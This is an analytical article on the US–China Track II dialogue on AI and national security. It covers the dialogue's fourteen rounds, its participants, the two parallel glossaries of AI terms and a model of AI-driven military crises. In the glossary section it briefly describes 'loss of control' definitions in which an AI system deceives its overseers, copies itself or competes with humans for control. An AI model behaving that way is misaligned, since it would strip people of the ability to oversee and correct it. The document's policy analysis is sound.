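# The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security: meetings, publications and influence since 2019

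## How the dialogue began, who takes part and when it has met

The US–China dialogue on AI and national security is a series of closed meetings between American and Chinese experts. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run it since October 2019. The experts discuss how each country might use artificial intelligence in weapons and other security systems, and how the two could avoid a war that starts with a malfunction or a misreading. They had met fourteen times by June 2026.

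Meetings like these, between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments, are called Track II (or Track 2) talks. Official talks between governments are called Track I. Track II agreements are not binding, which is a weakness, but R. David Edelman, a member of the US team who once worked in government, argued in the Brookings Institution podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that this also makes the talks useful. Experts can try out an idea while both governments keep "total deniability", and officials can later take it up or drop it. Edelman added that people in office have little time for a hundred hours of discussion about one problem.

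### Origins, money and the first year of silence

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), traces the dialogue to July 2019, when Tsinghua hosted the World Peace Forum, a security conference that included a special session on AI. Xiao recalled in a public webinar that people from Brookings then asked Fu Ying, the chair of CISS and a former vice foreign minister, about a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. The Brookings Institution published the transcript as *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The dialogue first met in Beijing in October 2019.

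Others at the webinar dated the dialogue's origins earlier. Chris Meserole, who helped set it up from the Brookings side, said it began in "2018 or so". Andrew Forrest, founder of the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, traced it to a conversation with an unnamed "very senior leader" about the danger of an AI arms race. These accounts can all be true, but they don't establish who had the idea first.

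Meserole wanted the dialogue partly because AI was improving fast, as the program AlphaGo had shown by beating the best human players at the board game Go. People in both capitals were talking about an arms race, and the two countries had very little contact on the subject. Meserole also drew on nuclear history. As he read it, norms against proliferation took shape between two powers first and spread to others later, so it made sense to begin with the two countries that were investing most in AI.

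Private donors funded the dialogue. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), Fu and John Allen, then president of Brookings, named four organizers: CISS, Brookings, Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute, a US think tank. Brookings's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the first official AI talks in May 2024, still credited Berggruen and Minderoo with the funding. CISS's notices of the 2023 and 2024 meetings mention Minderoo but not Berggruen, so Berggruen may have stepped back by then.

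For the first three meetings, the teams kept both the discussions and the findings confidential. Fu and Allen gave the first public account of the dialogue in December 2020, in a pair of essays in *Noema*, whose editor-in-chief co-founded the Berggruen Institute, one of the dialogue's sponsors. According to Meserole, confidentiality eased the pressure by letting people who barely trusted each other talk without an audience, and dinners and side conversations also helped. The 2024 Brookings commentary gives a second reason, that discretion would help the two governments gain the confidence to discuss the subject directly.

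Because the dialogue was private, the teams could also exchange memos. Before the early rounds, each team sent the other a memo on how it thought AI systems fail. Meserole considered these memos among the most useful things the teams did, because of an argument then common among people who wanted to field military AI quickly. They argued that if the other side did not understand how these systems fail, it would not bother with safeguards, and a country that did would fall behind. A memo showing that the other side understood the failures well undermined the first premise of that argument.

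The teams published their essays fourteen months after their first meeting. Meserole remembered "a few years" passing before they published anything, an understandable mistake because the fuller results took much longer. The teams' joint work on a glossary of AI terms was published only in August 2024.

### The fourteen rounds

Most of the dates below come from readouts, the short public summaries that one of the hosts issues after a meeting. The CISS readout of the sixth round (CISS 2022) lists the dates and places of the first six. The subject listed for the early meetings is the agenda that Fu and Allen gave for the first three rounds together.

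| Round | Date | Place | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing | Off-limits targets and data, human oversight, international norms |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich | Same agenda |
| 3 | 31 October 2020 | Online | Same agenda |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online | Unknown |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online | Military AI terms; five escalation scenarios |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online | Autonomous weapons; confidence-building measures; testing of AI systems |
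| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Unknown | Founding of a working group on terminology; rest unknown |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan | Terms; military scenarios; AI governance |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | First six glossary terms |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | Terms; AI companies; official talks; a crisis simulation |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | Risks of advanced AI; disinformation |
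| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | Terms for AI risks |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | Risk tiers; loss of control; non-state actors; AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control; non-state actors; nuclear and biological security |

The date and place of the seventh round are unknown. When CISS (2023) announced the first session of the terminology group on 10 August 2023, it said that seven rounds had taken place and that the seventh had created the group.

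The gap matters for a claim that the organizers make about themselves. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, wrote that the teams kept up two dialogues a year even when relations between the countries were at their worst. For most of the period that is about right. But nearly eighteen months separate the sixth round from the eighth, with a single meeting in between, so the rhythm slipped at least once. (Xiao and Zhu also say, in the same article, that the discussions "progressed haltingly", which fits the dates better.)

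In June 2026, Xiao, Sun and colleagues reported in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that the dialogue had met fourteen times. At two meetings a year, a fifteenth would fall in the second half of 2026, but there is no known record of one.

### From off-limits targets to loss of control

The first agenda was about AI-enabled weapons. According to Allen's essay, the teams discussed whether some targets or whole regions should be off limits to these weapons, how human oversight and proportionate force could prevent escalation, what data developers may use to train the weapons, and what the two countries should do about international norms. They also asked whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data, which could cause a system to mistake civilian targets for military ones.

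The next rounds took up narrower parts of these questions. CISS reported that in October 2021 the experts compared definitions and worked through five hypothetical cases in which autonomous systems made a conflict worse. In April 2022 they discussed lethal autonomous weapons. Everyone accepted that the use of force must comply with international law, but the participants recognized that it would be hard to settle how each side would interpret compliance and who would answer for a breach. They also discussed how to test AI systems before deployment.

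Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, joined the agenda in Milan in September 2023 as one of the military scenarios, alongside drone swarms (CISS, 2023). Ten days before that meeting, according to CISS (2023), the terminology group had agreed to add international AI governance as a topic. The Bali round in June 2024 had a session on the prospects of AI companies in both countries and another on the new official talks (CISS, 2024).

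The topics changed most clearly in Venice that October, when one session covered catastrophic risks from advanced AI and how to regulate it, and another covered AI-made disinformation (CISS, 2024). In Munich the following February, the teams proposed twenty terms for AI risks and each side defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Dubai meeting covered "loss of control", in which people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, and a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers. It also included exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to the meeting's readout (CISS, 2025). By February 2026, the topics included biological security and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend (CISS, 2026).

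The dialogue's topics have changed only in part. Fu and Allen were already worried about hackers and other non-state actors in 2020. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the scenarios, told the Brookings Institution webinar that the first set included the use of nuclear weapons. The Venice session on catastrophic risk also covered armed conflict. Biological security and alignment do seem to be new topics. The last session on rules for autonomous weapons recorded in any readout was in the sixth round, in April 2022.

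The agendas after Bali are a little odd given what the Chinese organizers had recommended. In April 2024, Xiao and Zhu expected that officials would find general AI governance easier to discuss than military AI, and said Track II talks on military AI therefore remained necessary. The next rounds largely turned away from military AI, and CISS has not explained why. Part of the reason is surely that the technology had changed a great deal since 2019. Another may be that terrorists with a pathogen threaten both countries, and experts can discuss that threat without talking about their own countries' arsenals.

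### The two teams

CISS's interim report, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), is the best source for the Chinese members and lists seventeen people with their posts. The American names come mostly from the readouts. The table groups the main participants by their employer at the time they took part, with a separate row for retired officers.

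| | US team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Host institution | John Allen, president of Brookings; Colin Kahl, Brookings scholar and Stanford professor; Ryan Hass, senior fellow at its China center; Melanie Sisson, fellow; Chris Meserole, director of its AI initiative | Fu Ying, chair of CISS; Xiao Qian and Chen Qi, deputy directors; Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting, fellows |
| Military universities | Jackie Kerr, senior research fellow, US National Defense University | Zhu Qichao, deputy director of a strategic studies institute, National University of Defense Technology |
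| State-linked institutes | None named | Liu Chong, director of international security studies, China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations; Lu Chuanying, deputy director of a policy institute, Shanghai Institutes for International Studies |
| Other universities | Jacquelyn Schneider, fellow, Hoover Institution at Stanford; R. David Edelman, director of a technology and security project, MIT | Li Qiang, director of the Military Law Institute, China University of Political Science and Law; Qi Haotian, assistant professor, Peking University |
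| AI companies | Michael Sellitto, head of geopolitics and security, Anthropic | None named |
| Retired officers | John Allen, Marine Corps general | Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, senior colonels, both formerly of China's National Defense University |

The American participants included Sellitto, from a firm that builds the most advanced AI models, who moderated the Milan session on military scenarios and spoke twice in Bali. CISS's list contains lawyers, international relations scholars and an engineer who studies how people work with machines, but nobody from a Chinese AI company. That absence matters more for discussions of loss of control than it did when the subject was the law of targeting.

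Allen and Fu first led the dialogue. Allen was a retired four-star general who had commanded the international force in Afghanistan. Gardels notes in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* that Fu had also chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. Both gave remarks at the sixth round in April 2022. By the Milan meeting seventeen months later, Kahl was speaking for the Americans. He had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, which was then still in office, and in January 2025 he described leading the US delegation "for the past couple of years". CISS gave no reason for the change in its Milan readout. A readout of the seventh round might show when it happened, but that is the only round without one.

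Fu also stops appearing in the readouts at that point and is not on the 2024 list. Since then, Xiao and Chen have spoken for the Chinese side, as did CISS director Da Wei in Dubai. Hass has provided the most continuity among the Americans. He was US project lead in 2021 and was still speaking publicly for the dialogue in July 2026.

### How unofficial is it?

In the 2026 podcast, Hass described Track II as talks between former officials and experts without a government affiliation. Some members do not fit that description. Kerr worked at a university of the US Defense Department and led the Bali session on terms with Dong Ting. Zhu, whom CISS called the Chinese project lead in 2021 and 2022, worked at a university of the Chinese armed forces. Zhu is missing from the 2024 list, but that list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Without their names or employers,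 an outsider cannot tell how close the Chinese team is to the state.

The governments were also more closely connected to the meetings than the label suggests. According to Xiao and Zhu, both think tanks invited official observers, sent summary reports to government departments and kept their governments informed of progress. Xiao and Zhu do not say which departments received the reports or which rounds the observers attended.

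The word "unofficial" still accurately describes the participants' authority. Allen wrote in 2020 that the shared understandings were those of the experts and not necessarily of their governments, and nobody has produced evidence that a participant was negotiating on instructions. But the word is misleading if it suggests private scholars working at a distance from the state. The organizers wanted officials to hear what was said, and the dialogue would have had little point if nobody in government followed it. The drawback is that someone on a military payroll may be less free to depart from the official line, and readers of the published record cannot tell when this affected what a participant said.

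### What the readouts can support

CISS, the Chinese host, wrote most of the readouts. They are good evidence for the meetings' dates, locations, agendas and session chairs, but even these details need checking. CISS's Dubai readout calls Kahl a former deputy secretary of defense, a more senior job than Kahl held. The 2024 Brookings commentary is also wrong to place the meetings in neutral countries, since the first round was in Beijing.

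The readouts are much weaker evidence of what participants argued over. In a typical readout, "both sides believed" something hard to object to, such as that regulation should be effective, and then agreed to keep talking. Some disagreements emerged at the 2025 webinar, where Hass said that the Chinese experts had seemed more doubtful about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking in every area. Lu said outright that current methods would not lead to AGI. Xiao replied that Chinese experts were themselves fiercely divided over whether it was near. Schneider complained that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were "still waiting" for comparable documents from China. Xiao, for the Chinese side, said that new sanctions made the meetings harder to hold.

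None of that appears in the readouts of the rounds before the webinar. CISS's summaries also describe every round as having gone well, although Hass, after seven years in the dialogue, said in the Brookings Institution podcast that progress had been "very jagged", with some rounds that seemed to achieve nothing and others that moved things forward quickly. He did not say which were which.

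## The two glossaries of AI terms and where they differ

The dialogue's best-known product is a pair of glossaries, but people often describe it as a single glossary that both teams agreed on. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the work, called it a "common glossary" at the Brookings Institution webinar in January 2025. Xu (2025) reported in the *China Daily* article *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* that Colin Kahl had spoken of a "shared glossary". In the transcript, Kahl says only that the two teams worked together to build a glossary.

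American experts wrote one glossary of AI terms and Chinese experts wrote the other. The two mostly use the same headings, but their definitions often differ. Brookings (2024), which publishes the American glossary, accurately calls them "parallel glossaries".

### Why the teams wrote two

Kahl told the webinar that the teams noticed early on that they had no shared definitions of key AI terms, which made it hard to know exactly what the other side meant. According to the Brookings Institution commentary of April 2024, the teams decided against agreeing on common definitions because they did not want a "lowest common denominator", and instead set out and compared the definitions each government's agencies had published.

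Keeping two glossaries makes sense for people who can't speak for their governments. If a dozen scholars had agreed on a new definition of an autonomous weapon, neither military would have had any reason to use it, and an official reading it would not have learned how the other military uses the term. Dong Ting, who joined the dialogue through its terminology group, said at the webinar that the point was to understand "why we define things differently".

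Xiao Qian seems to have hoped for a joint glossary. Xiao reminded the same audience that the five recognized nuclear powers had published one for nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions, and asked why China and the United States could not do the same for AI. The teams saved a lot of time by giving up on agreement. Their terminology group first met in August 2023, and both glossaries were out a year later.

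### What came out, and when

In its interim report of April 2024, Tsinghua CISS reported that the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and that 25 terms had achieved "joint interpretation". CISS dated this count to February 2023, six months before the terminology group first met, so the date may be an error for February 2024. The teams met in Munich in February 2024 and discussed their first six terms: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, human-machine interaction, and the pair "autonomy and automation".

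Both teams published their glossaries on 30 August 2024. The American glossary and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) have the same 26 headings in the same order. The Americans added nine risk terms on 15 March 2025, and CISS published its own nine a week later.

One more American term followed on 20 January 2026, and the list now has 36. Brookings does not name the new term, but it appears to be "loss of control", the only entry left after counting the nine. Tsinghua CISS posted the third Chinese report, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), on its website the same day. That report covers only "loss of control".

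"Joint interpretation" most likely means that the teams had settled which terms to pair up and that each team understood what the other meant. It can't mean that they agreed on wording, because the definitions they then published are not the same. The count of 25 is close to the 26 shared headings, and some Chinese entries reflect the pairing, since they begin with a note that Chinese military language has no exact equivalent and then give the nearest one. CISS described the goal as "fostering common understanding while acknowledging differences", which would also fit this reading.

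### The same heading over different things

Some differences hardly matter, such as those between the definitions of artificial intelligence. The US team quotes the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy, which defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally take human intelligence, such as recognizing patterns or making predictions. The Chinese team quotes a 2018 white paper on technical standards, which defines it as the theories, methods, technologies and systems that use digital computers to simulate and extend human intelligence and "obtain optimal results". The American definition describes a capability and the Chinese one is closer to a branch of engineering, but both would cover a chatbot and the software that lets a missile recognize a ship.

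(Chinese readers get a slightly longer entry. In the Chinese-language edition, Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), the team also quotes an article by Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and colleagues. They argue that AI has entered a third generation, which has to combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power if it is to be safe and reliable. The English edition has no such passage.)

The entries on swarms differ much more. The US team defines a swarm as a group of robots that coordinate their actions to reach a goal, and an "intelligent" swarm as a network of uncrewed vehicles working under some human direction. The first Chinese definition is of a collection of AI computing units under unified control, with a note that these may be servers, so it describes a data center. The Chinese team took it from a national standard on information technology, probably because the Chinese word *jiqun* can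 mean either a cluster of computers or a swarm of drones. A second Chinese definition, from a textbook, describes simple individuals that solve a complex task by cooperating without central control. It is closer to the American idea but doesn't mention vehicles or weapons. Negotiators who used these entries to draft a limit on swarms could therefore start with definitions of different technologies.

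Military command is harder to translate because the two armed forces divide it differently. The Americans define the chain of command as the succession of officers through which command passes down. The Chinese team says the closest Chinese term is "command relationship", a line of authority that runs from the top to the basic combat unit and that commanders may rearrange as operations require.

The glossaries differ more on "decision point". In US usage, it is a place and time at which a commander or staff expects to make a key decision, so planners can mark it on a schedule in advance. The Chinese team defines it as the act of deciding, in which a commander receives an order, works out what the superior intends, judges the situation and settles what the troops will do. Under a rule that "a human must be present at every decision point", an American officer would know which moments to staff.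 Under the Chinese definition, the rule would add little, because a decision point already involves a commander making the decision.

The most revealing difference is in the entries under "chain of decision", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The US team uses definitions from a 2013 Pentagon manual on targeting, which describe work by military staff and do not mention AI. In the Chinese entries, the AI system identifies the target, then verifies it and confirms that it is a lawful object of attack. Under "operation authorization", the system receives authority to make decisions within set limits, with humans supervising. The US team writes elsewhere that people or systems who carry out a commander's control often act on the commander's behalf without holding authority themselves.

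The Chinese glossary describes how an AI-enabled system might work, while the American glossary uses definitions copied from before such systems were common. This difference does not show that China plans to hand targeting to machines and the United States does not. A reader who compared only the published words could easily conclude that, however, which is the kind of misreading the glossaries are meant to prevent.

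The Chinese team also mixes definitions with rules more often. Its entry on trustworthy AI largely lists what developers should do, and says transparency must not harm "national interests". That exception would matter a great deal if the two countries ever agreed to tell each other how their military systems work.

### A drone that can be called back

The US team takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from a 2023 Pentagon directive. The term covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive explicitly includes weapons with a human supervisor who can override them.

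The Chinese team quotes policy in place of a definition. The quotations come from the *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which China submitted to UN talks on conventional weapons in Geneva. In the quoted passages, China says that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern in a system that only gathers intelligence, and that general bans could damage countries' legitimate defense. It wants to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. To be unacceptable, a weapon must have at least five features at once.

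An armed drone that searches an area, picks its own targets and attacks without human approval is clearly an autonomous weapon under the US definition, even if its operator can call it back at any time before it strikes. The table shows how the Chinese test applies to such a drone.

| Feature of an "unacceptable" weapon | Does the recallable drone have it? |
|---|---|
| It carries enough force to kill | Yes |
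| No human intervenes or has control at any stage of the mission | Doubtful, since the operator can step in |
| Nobody can stop it once it is active | No |
| It kills regardless of conditions, setting or target | No, if it can tell a tank from a bus |
| It learns and expands its functions beyond what humans predicted | No, if its software is fixed |

The third row is enough to keep the drone out of the unacceptable class. It could well count as acceptable. For that, a weapon must stay under human control and follow the laws of war, and humans must be able to intervene at any time. (The Chinese edition is more specific here and says that humans can halt the weapon's operation at any time. The English edition also labels the third feature "irreversibility", which a reader might take to mean that the damage is permanent. The Chinese term means that the weapon can't be terminated.)

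If a diplomat proposed to "ban autonomous weapons", an American official applying the Pentagon's definition would take this to cover the drone and every other weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself, supervised or not. A Chinese official could support a ban on the unacceptable class and keep the drone. If the two sides signed such a ban without defining the term, China could field recallable drones and honestly say it was complying, while Washington accused it of cheating.

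The Chinese ban would also be very narrow. It would not cover an indiscriminate weapon that nobody can stop, as long as the weapon did not learn, because it would have only four of the five required features. Such a weapon would not count as acceptable either, since it could not follow the laws of war. Some of the worst weapons imaginable would therefore belong to neither class.

China's position has changed since it first proposed these features. According to the online essay *China's position on autonomous weapons*, in 2018 China used the five features to define all lethal autonomous weapons and also endorsed a binding treaty on them. The recallable drone would not have met that definition. In 2022 China applied the features only to the class it wanted to ban, so it could call the drone autonomous without banning it. The two governments are therefore closer on what the words mean than they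 were in 2018, and their remaining disagreement is about what to prohibit.

Replacing the ban with a requirement for "meaningful human control" would not solve the problem, because the two teams define the phrase differently. The US team borrows a three-part definition from a 2015 think-tank paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It requires that people make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to make sure the attack is lawful, and that the weapon has been designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it. The person who launches the drone might meet all three conditions before takeoff. The Chinese team understands the phrase to mean that a human confirms at critical points, including just before a strike, so a drone that attacks without this confirmation does not meet its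 definition.

The Chinese definition of "meaningful human control" is stricter than the American one, but it commits nobody, because the Chinese team begins by saying that this is "not an official military term". The US team lists the Pentagon's own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", separately under trustworthy AI. The heading in the Chinese edition literally reads "purposeful human control", which does not imply that the control is adequate.

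### The risk terms

The teams turned to risk partly because, as Dong told the webinar, everyone agreed that AI risks needed managing but nobody was sure which risks they meant. Some turned out to be existing concerns about cybersecurity that AI had made worse. The Brookings page lists all nine American terms, but the CISS web page announcing its own nine risk terms neither lists them nor quotes their definitions.

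The US team defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that permanently harms at least 20% of a country's population, or that makes at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable at once, though not necessarily permanently. It defines an existential risk the same way, but for the whole world. The footnote cites a book on US defense planning in the 1960s, when the Pentagon used similar percentages to decide how much of the Soviet Union its nuclear forces had to be able to destroy.

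These thresholds fit nuclear war better than they fit AI. China has about 1.4 billion people, so its population threshold is about 280 million. A pandemic started with the help of AI could kill 100 million people in China and still fall short of it, but a cyberattack that shut down half the country's infrastructure for an afternoon would count as a catastrophe. "Existential" is also much weaker here than in most writing on AI, where it usually means human extinction or something about as final. Here it includes permanent harm to a fifth of humanity, which most people would survive.

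The US team adapted its definition of escalation from a 2024 vocabulary by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Under this definition, military activity escalates when it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. The escalation is intentional if the state meant to cross the threshold, and unintentional if it did not mean to or did not foresee that it would. The definition is useful when machines are involved because one side's opinion is enough to create a threshold, so an AI-enabled patrol boat could cross one that its owners did not know existed.

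The American definition of strategic stability is less helpful because it leaves out accidental war. It describes a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using force against the other. Two countries could meet this definition and still be at risk of a war started by a software fault, the kind of accident the dialogue set out to prevent. The US team covers that risk under a separate term, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which is close to the idea behind Melanie Sisson's crisis model.

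Both sides have published definitions of "loss of control", and they differ in scope. The American definition covers situations in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because the system deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese definition, by the military lawyer Li Qiang, applies if either the system does not operate according to the objectives that humans intended or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

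The first part of Li's definition covers many ordinary failures. Suppose a targeting program labels a farm truck as a missile launcher, and the operator notices and switches the program off. Li's definition covers this case because the program did not do what people intended, but the American definition does not, because the operator was in charge throughout.

Li also includes the loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might get from an AI model. American experts would more likely call this misuse, since the model may be doing exactly what its user asks. So if a Chinese official reported a "loss of control incident", an American might imagine a system escaping its operators when a chatbot had actually given a user dangerous information.

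Both teams fear AI that can replicate itself. The Americans list self-replication, and Li quotes a Chinese governance framework that describes an AI acquiring outside resources, replicating itself and competing with humans for control.

Li also proposes applying to AI systems two tests that international law uses to decide when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means helping to organize, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as paying for or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. Courts use these tests to decide who is responsible, and a weapon that has escaped its operators would by definition fail the stricter test, effective control. A state might then argue that it was not responsible for what the weapon did. Any agreement that used the analogy would have to rule out that argument.

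The teams met in Munich in February 2026, three weeks after both entries appeared. According to CISS, they spent part of the meeting again clarifying the terms around "loss of control."

### How much the glossaries can do

The glossaries are most useful where they show that the two sides understand a familiar phrase differently. Anyone who compares the two entries on autonomous weapons will know to ask which weapons a ban would cover, and whether it would include weapons that can be recalled. A single agreed definition would have made these questions less clear, because the teams would have had to obscure their differences to agree on it.

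Readers have to compare the definitions themselves, because the teams published them in separate documents on separate websites without explaining where or why they differ. Dong said that the reasons for the differences were the valuable part, and most of those were discussed in meetings but not published. A third document with the entries in two columns and an explanatory paragraph under each would probably help an official more than another ten terms.

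Brookings says that none of the definitions is authoritative and that government policy will supersede them. The Chinese working group included Zhu Qichao and another scholar from the National University of Defense Technology. They know how the Chinese military uses these terms, which makes the group's entries more informative.

Many of the sources are also old. The US team takes one definition of unmanned systems from a 2004 source and a definition of an unmanned platform from the 2012 version of the weapons directive, though it quotes the 2023 version elsewhere. For trustworthy AI, it quotes a 2022 draft of a federal risk framework that has since been finalized. Chinese entries cite military dictionaries from 2000 and 2011. The five-feature test is based on a 2022 Chinese text, and China has since submitted a newer *Working paper* (2025) to the UN weapons talks.

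The glossaries seem dated more because of the terms they omit than because of their footnotes. Neither the 36 American terms nor the 26 Chinese headings from 2024 include "large language model", "generative AI" or "AI agent", although the teams had already discussed large language models in Milan in September 2023. Brookings calls its glossary a "living document" but has added only one term since March 2025.

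It is unclear whether the glossaries have been useful to anyone outside the dialogue. At the webinar, Forrest urged the world to follow the example, and Jacquelyn Schneider said the "alphabet soup" of AI terms showed why the work mattered. Everyone who praised the work there had taken part in the dialogue or funded it, and nobody gave an example of a government or negotiator using one of the definitions.

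## What the teams published on military AI and crises

Even if each military understands what the other means by an autonomous weapon, both still need to know what to do when one goes wrong. The teams had been working on that problem since 2019. They began with general principles, then discussed hypothetical crises, and in 2025 published a model of how an AI-powered military crisis unfolds.

### The principles of 2020

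In the essays that Fu and Allen published in December 2020, Allen listed three points that both teams had affirmed. Countries should use AI-enabled weapons in line with international law, especially the principles of distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality. The weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", and the two sides should keep talking.

That left most of the agenda of the first three rounds open. The teams did not name any target that an AI-enabled weapon may never attack or any data that its developers may never use, and the phrase about oversight is broad enough to cover almost any weapon that a person can switch off. The legal point has more substance, because Allen took it to mean that countries must train both developers and operators in the law and hold both responsible. Both teams also worried that machine-learning systems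 fail in unexpected ways and act fast enough to escalate a conflict, so they wanted more testing and more research into AI whose decisions people can explain.

Fu and Allen may not have meant the same thing by proportionality. Allen pairs it with distinction, as lawyers do when they mean the rule against attacks that harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain. Fu derives it from the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, under which a country's response must match the seriousness of the attack on it. A drone strike on one missile launcher in a crowded town could satisfy Fu's rule and break Allen's. (Fu also wants to limit harm to civilians, but treats that as a separate point.)

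Fu did not expect countries to agree on a total ban on AI weapons and thought applying existing law was more practical. But Fu also wanted countries to prohibit decision-support systems "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, that would have banned every such system in 2020, since no software was aware of its responsibilities. Allen's essay does not propose a similar prohibition.

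The Chinese team also proposed grading weapons by autonomy, for example as semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated or fully automated. The names resemble those engineers use for levels of automation in self-driving cars. Fu hoped the grades would clarify what humans must do at each level, but did not say what separates one level from the next. Separating the levels is harder for a weapon than for a car, because a drone might fly itself across a border but still need a person's order to fire. The 2024 Chinese glossary entry used the "acceptable" and "unacceptable" classes instead.

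### A nuclear understanding that only one host reported

On 5 April 2024, Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl published the Brookings commentary on the dialogue, and CISS posted its interim report a day later. Hass and Kahl reported a "common understanding" that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Allen had not listed this among the points of agreement in 2020.

The CISS report does not mention nuclear weapons. It lists risks such as unpredictable systems, biased algorithms and misuse by terrorists, describes the work on terms and scenarios, and calls for caution. It also leaves out the shared views on international law and human oversight, which Hass and Kahl repeated and Allen had already published with Fu. The omission of nuclear weapons is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese team disagreed about them.

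The evidence that the teams had agreed by April 2024 comes from the American side. Kahl repeated the claim at the January 2025 webinar, and none of the Chinese panelists objected. But by then Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had endorsed the same principle, which made the claim easy to accept. When CISS reported on the Dubai round later that year, it credited the consensus to the two presidents.

### The scenario exercises

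Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, described the exercises at the Brookings Institution webinar. The early ones were simple hypotheticals, which she hoped would get people to set aside their talking points. The subjects included accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, AI-generated disinformation and the use of nuclear weapons. The two sides took turns writing the scenarios. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese could also play on the same team and respond to an AI-enabled mistake during a conventional war. Schneider deliberately did not reveal whether China or the United States had made the mistake.

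Hiding the culprit makes it easier for a retired Chinese colonel and a former Pentagon official to admit that their own side could cause an accident. But it also removes the two governments' suspicion of each other, which would matter a great deal in a real crisis. A mixed team can't show how Beijing would read a move by Washington. The design suits the aim Schneider described, which was to find dangers that both countries share rather than to predict the future.

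The readouts give little more than the topics. After the five escalation cases of October 2021, CISS reported that both sides wanted safeguards at every stage from development to operation, and extra restraint in "high-risk areas", which it did not identify. In Bali in June 2024, Schneider ran a crisis simulation in which groups discussed what could go wrong with different uses of AI and how to prevent escalation. CISS did not report their recommendations. In Dubai, the teams also used specific cases to discuss how to manage different levels of risk, but no results from those cases or that round's two exercises are public.

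Lu Chuanying, who played in the games, told the webinar that AI could give commanders better information faster but also create uncertainty that leads to escalation, and that almost everyone wanted a human in the loop. Schneider said the games had exposed real disagreements, and that the scenarios each side wrote showed what it feared most. She did not say what the disagreements were or what each side feared. Those details would be more informative to outsiders than another list of topics.

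The teams planned to publish more. In its April 2024 interim report, CISS announced a working group to draw up principles for designing scenarios and gather the insights into a "comprehensive publication". Xiao and colleagues' June 2026 list of the project's output included research reports and three reports on terminology, but no volume of scenarios.

### Sisson's model of a crisis

The most detailed public work on military AI is *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), in which Sisson sets out a model of a crisis and Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian reply to it. Brookings most likely published the paper in November 2025 or shortly before, because Xiao's reply cites the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 and CISS reposted that reply on 18 November, two days after the Dubai meeting ended.

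Sisson distinguishes two ways to protect civilians from an AI-powered military crisis. Governance makes a crisis less likely, and preparedness reduces the harm if one happens. To decide what to govern, Sisson divides such a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response.

Suppose a solar storm distorts the navigation signal of an armed naval drone (the initiation). The drone enters another country's waters and fires on a fishing boat (the action), killing eight people (the effect). That country sinks the drone and sends its own AI-guided aircraft to the area (the response), and one of them may now malfunction too. Sisson's model allows for this kind of loop, in which an AI-enabled response starts another round of the crisis.

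Sisson sorts the technical failures that can start a crisis into three kinds:

- an error in the AI model that people can identify, such as an ordinary bug;
- an error they can't identify, because the model is a black box or is itself malicious;
- an unintended distortion of a signal by the natural world, as in the solar storm.

A government can also start a crisis by how it uses an AI-enabled system. Sisson distinguishes disrupting the other side's systems, for instance by corrupting data or flooding a network, from destroying them by cyberattack or physical force. Each can be intentional, or it can be accidental or unauthorized, which makes four kinds of use.

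The model is most useful for examining the gap between initiation and action. The country whose fishermen died sees only a drone opening fire. It has to choose a response without knowing whether the cause was a solar storm, a software bug or an order from the drone's owner. Separating the phases shows where each measure would apply. A rule about testing software would address the initiation, and a hotline would help with the response.

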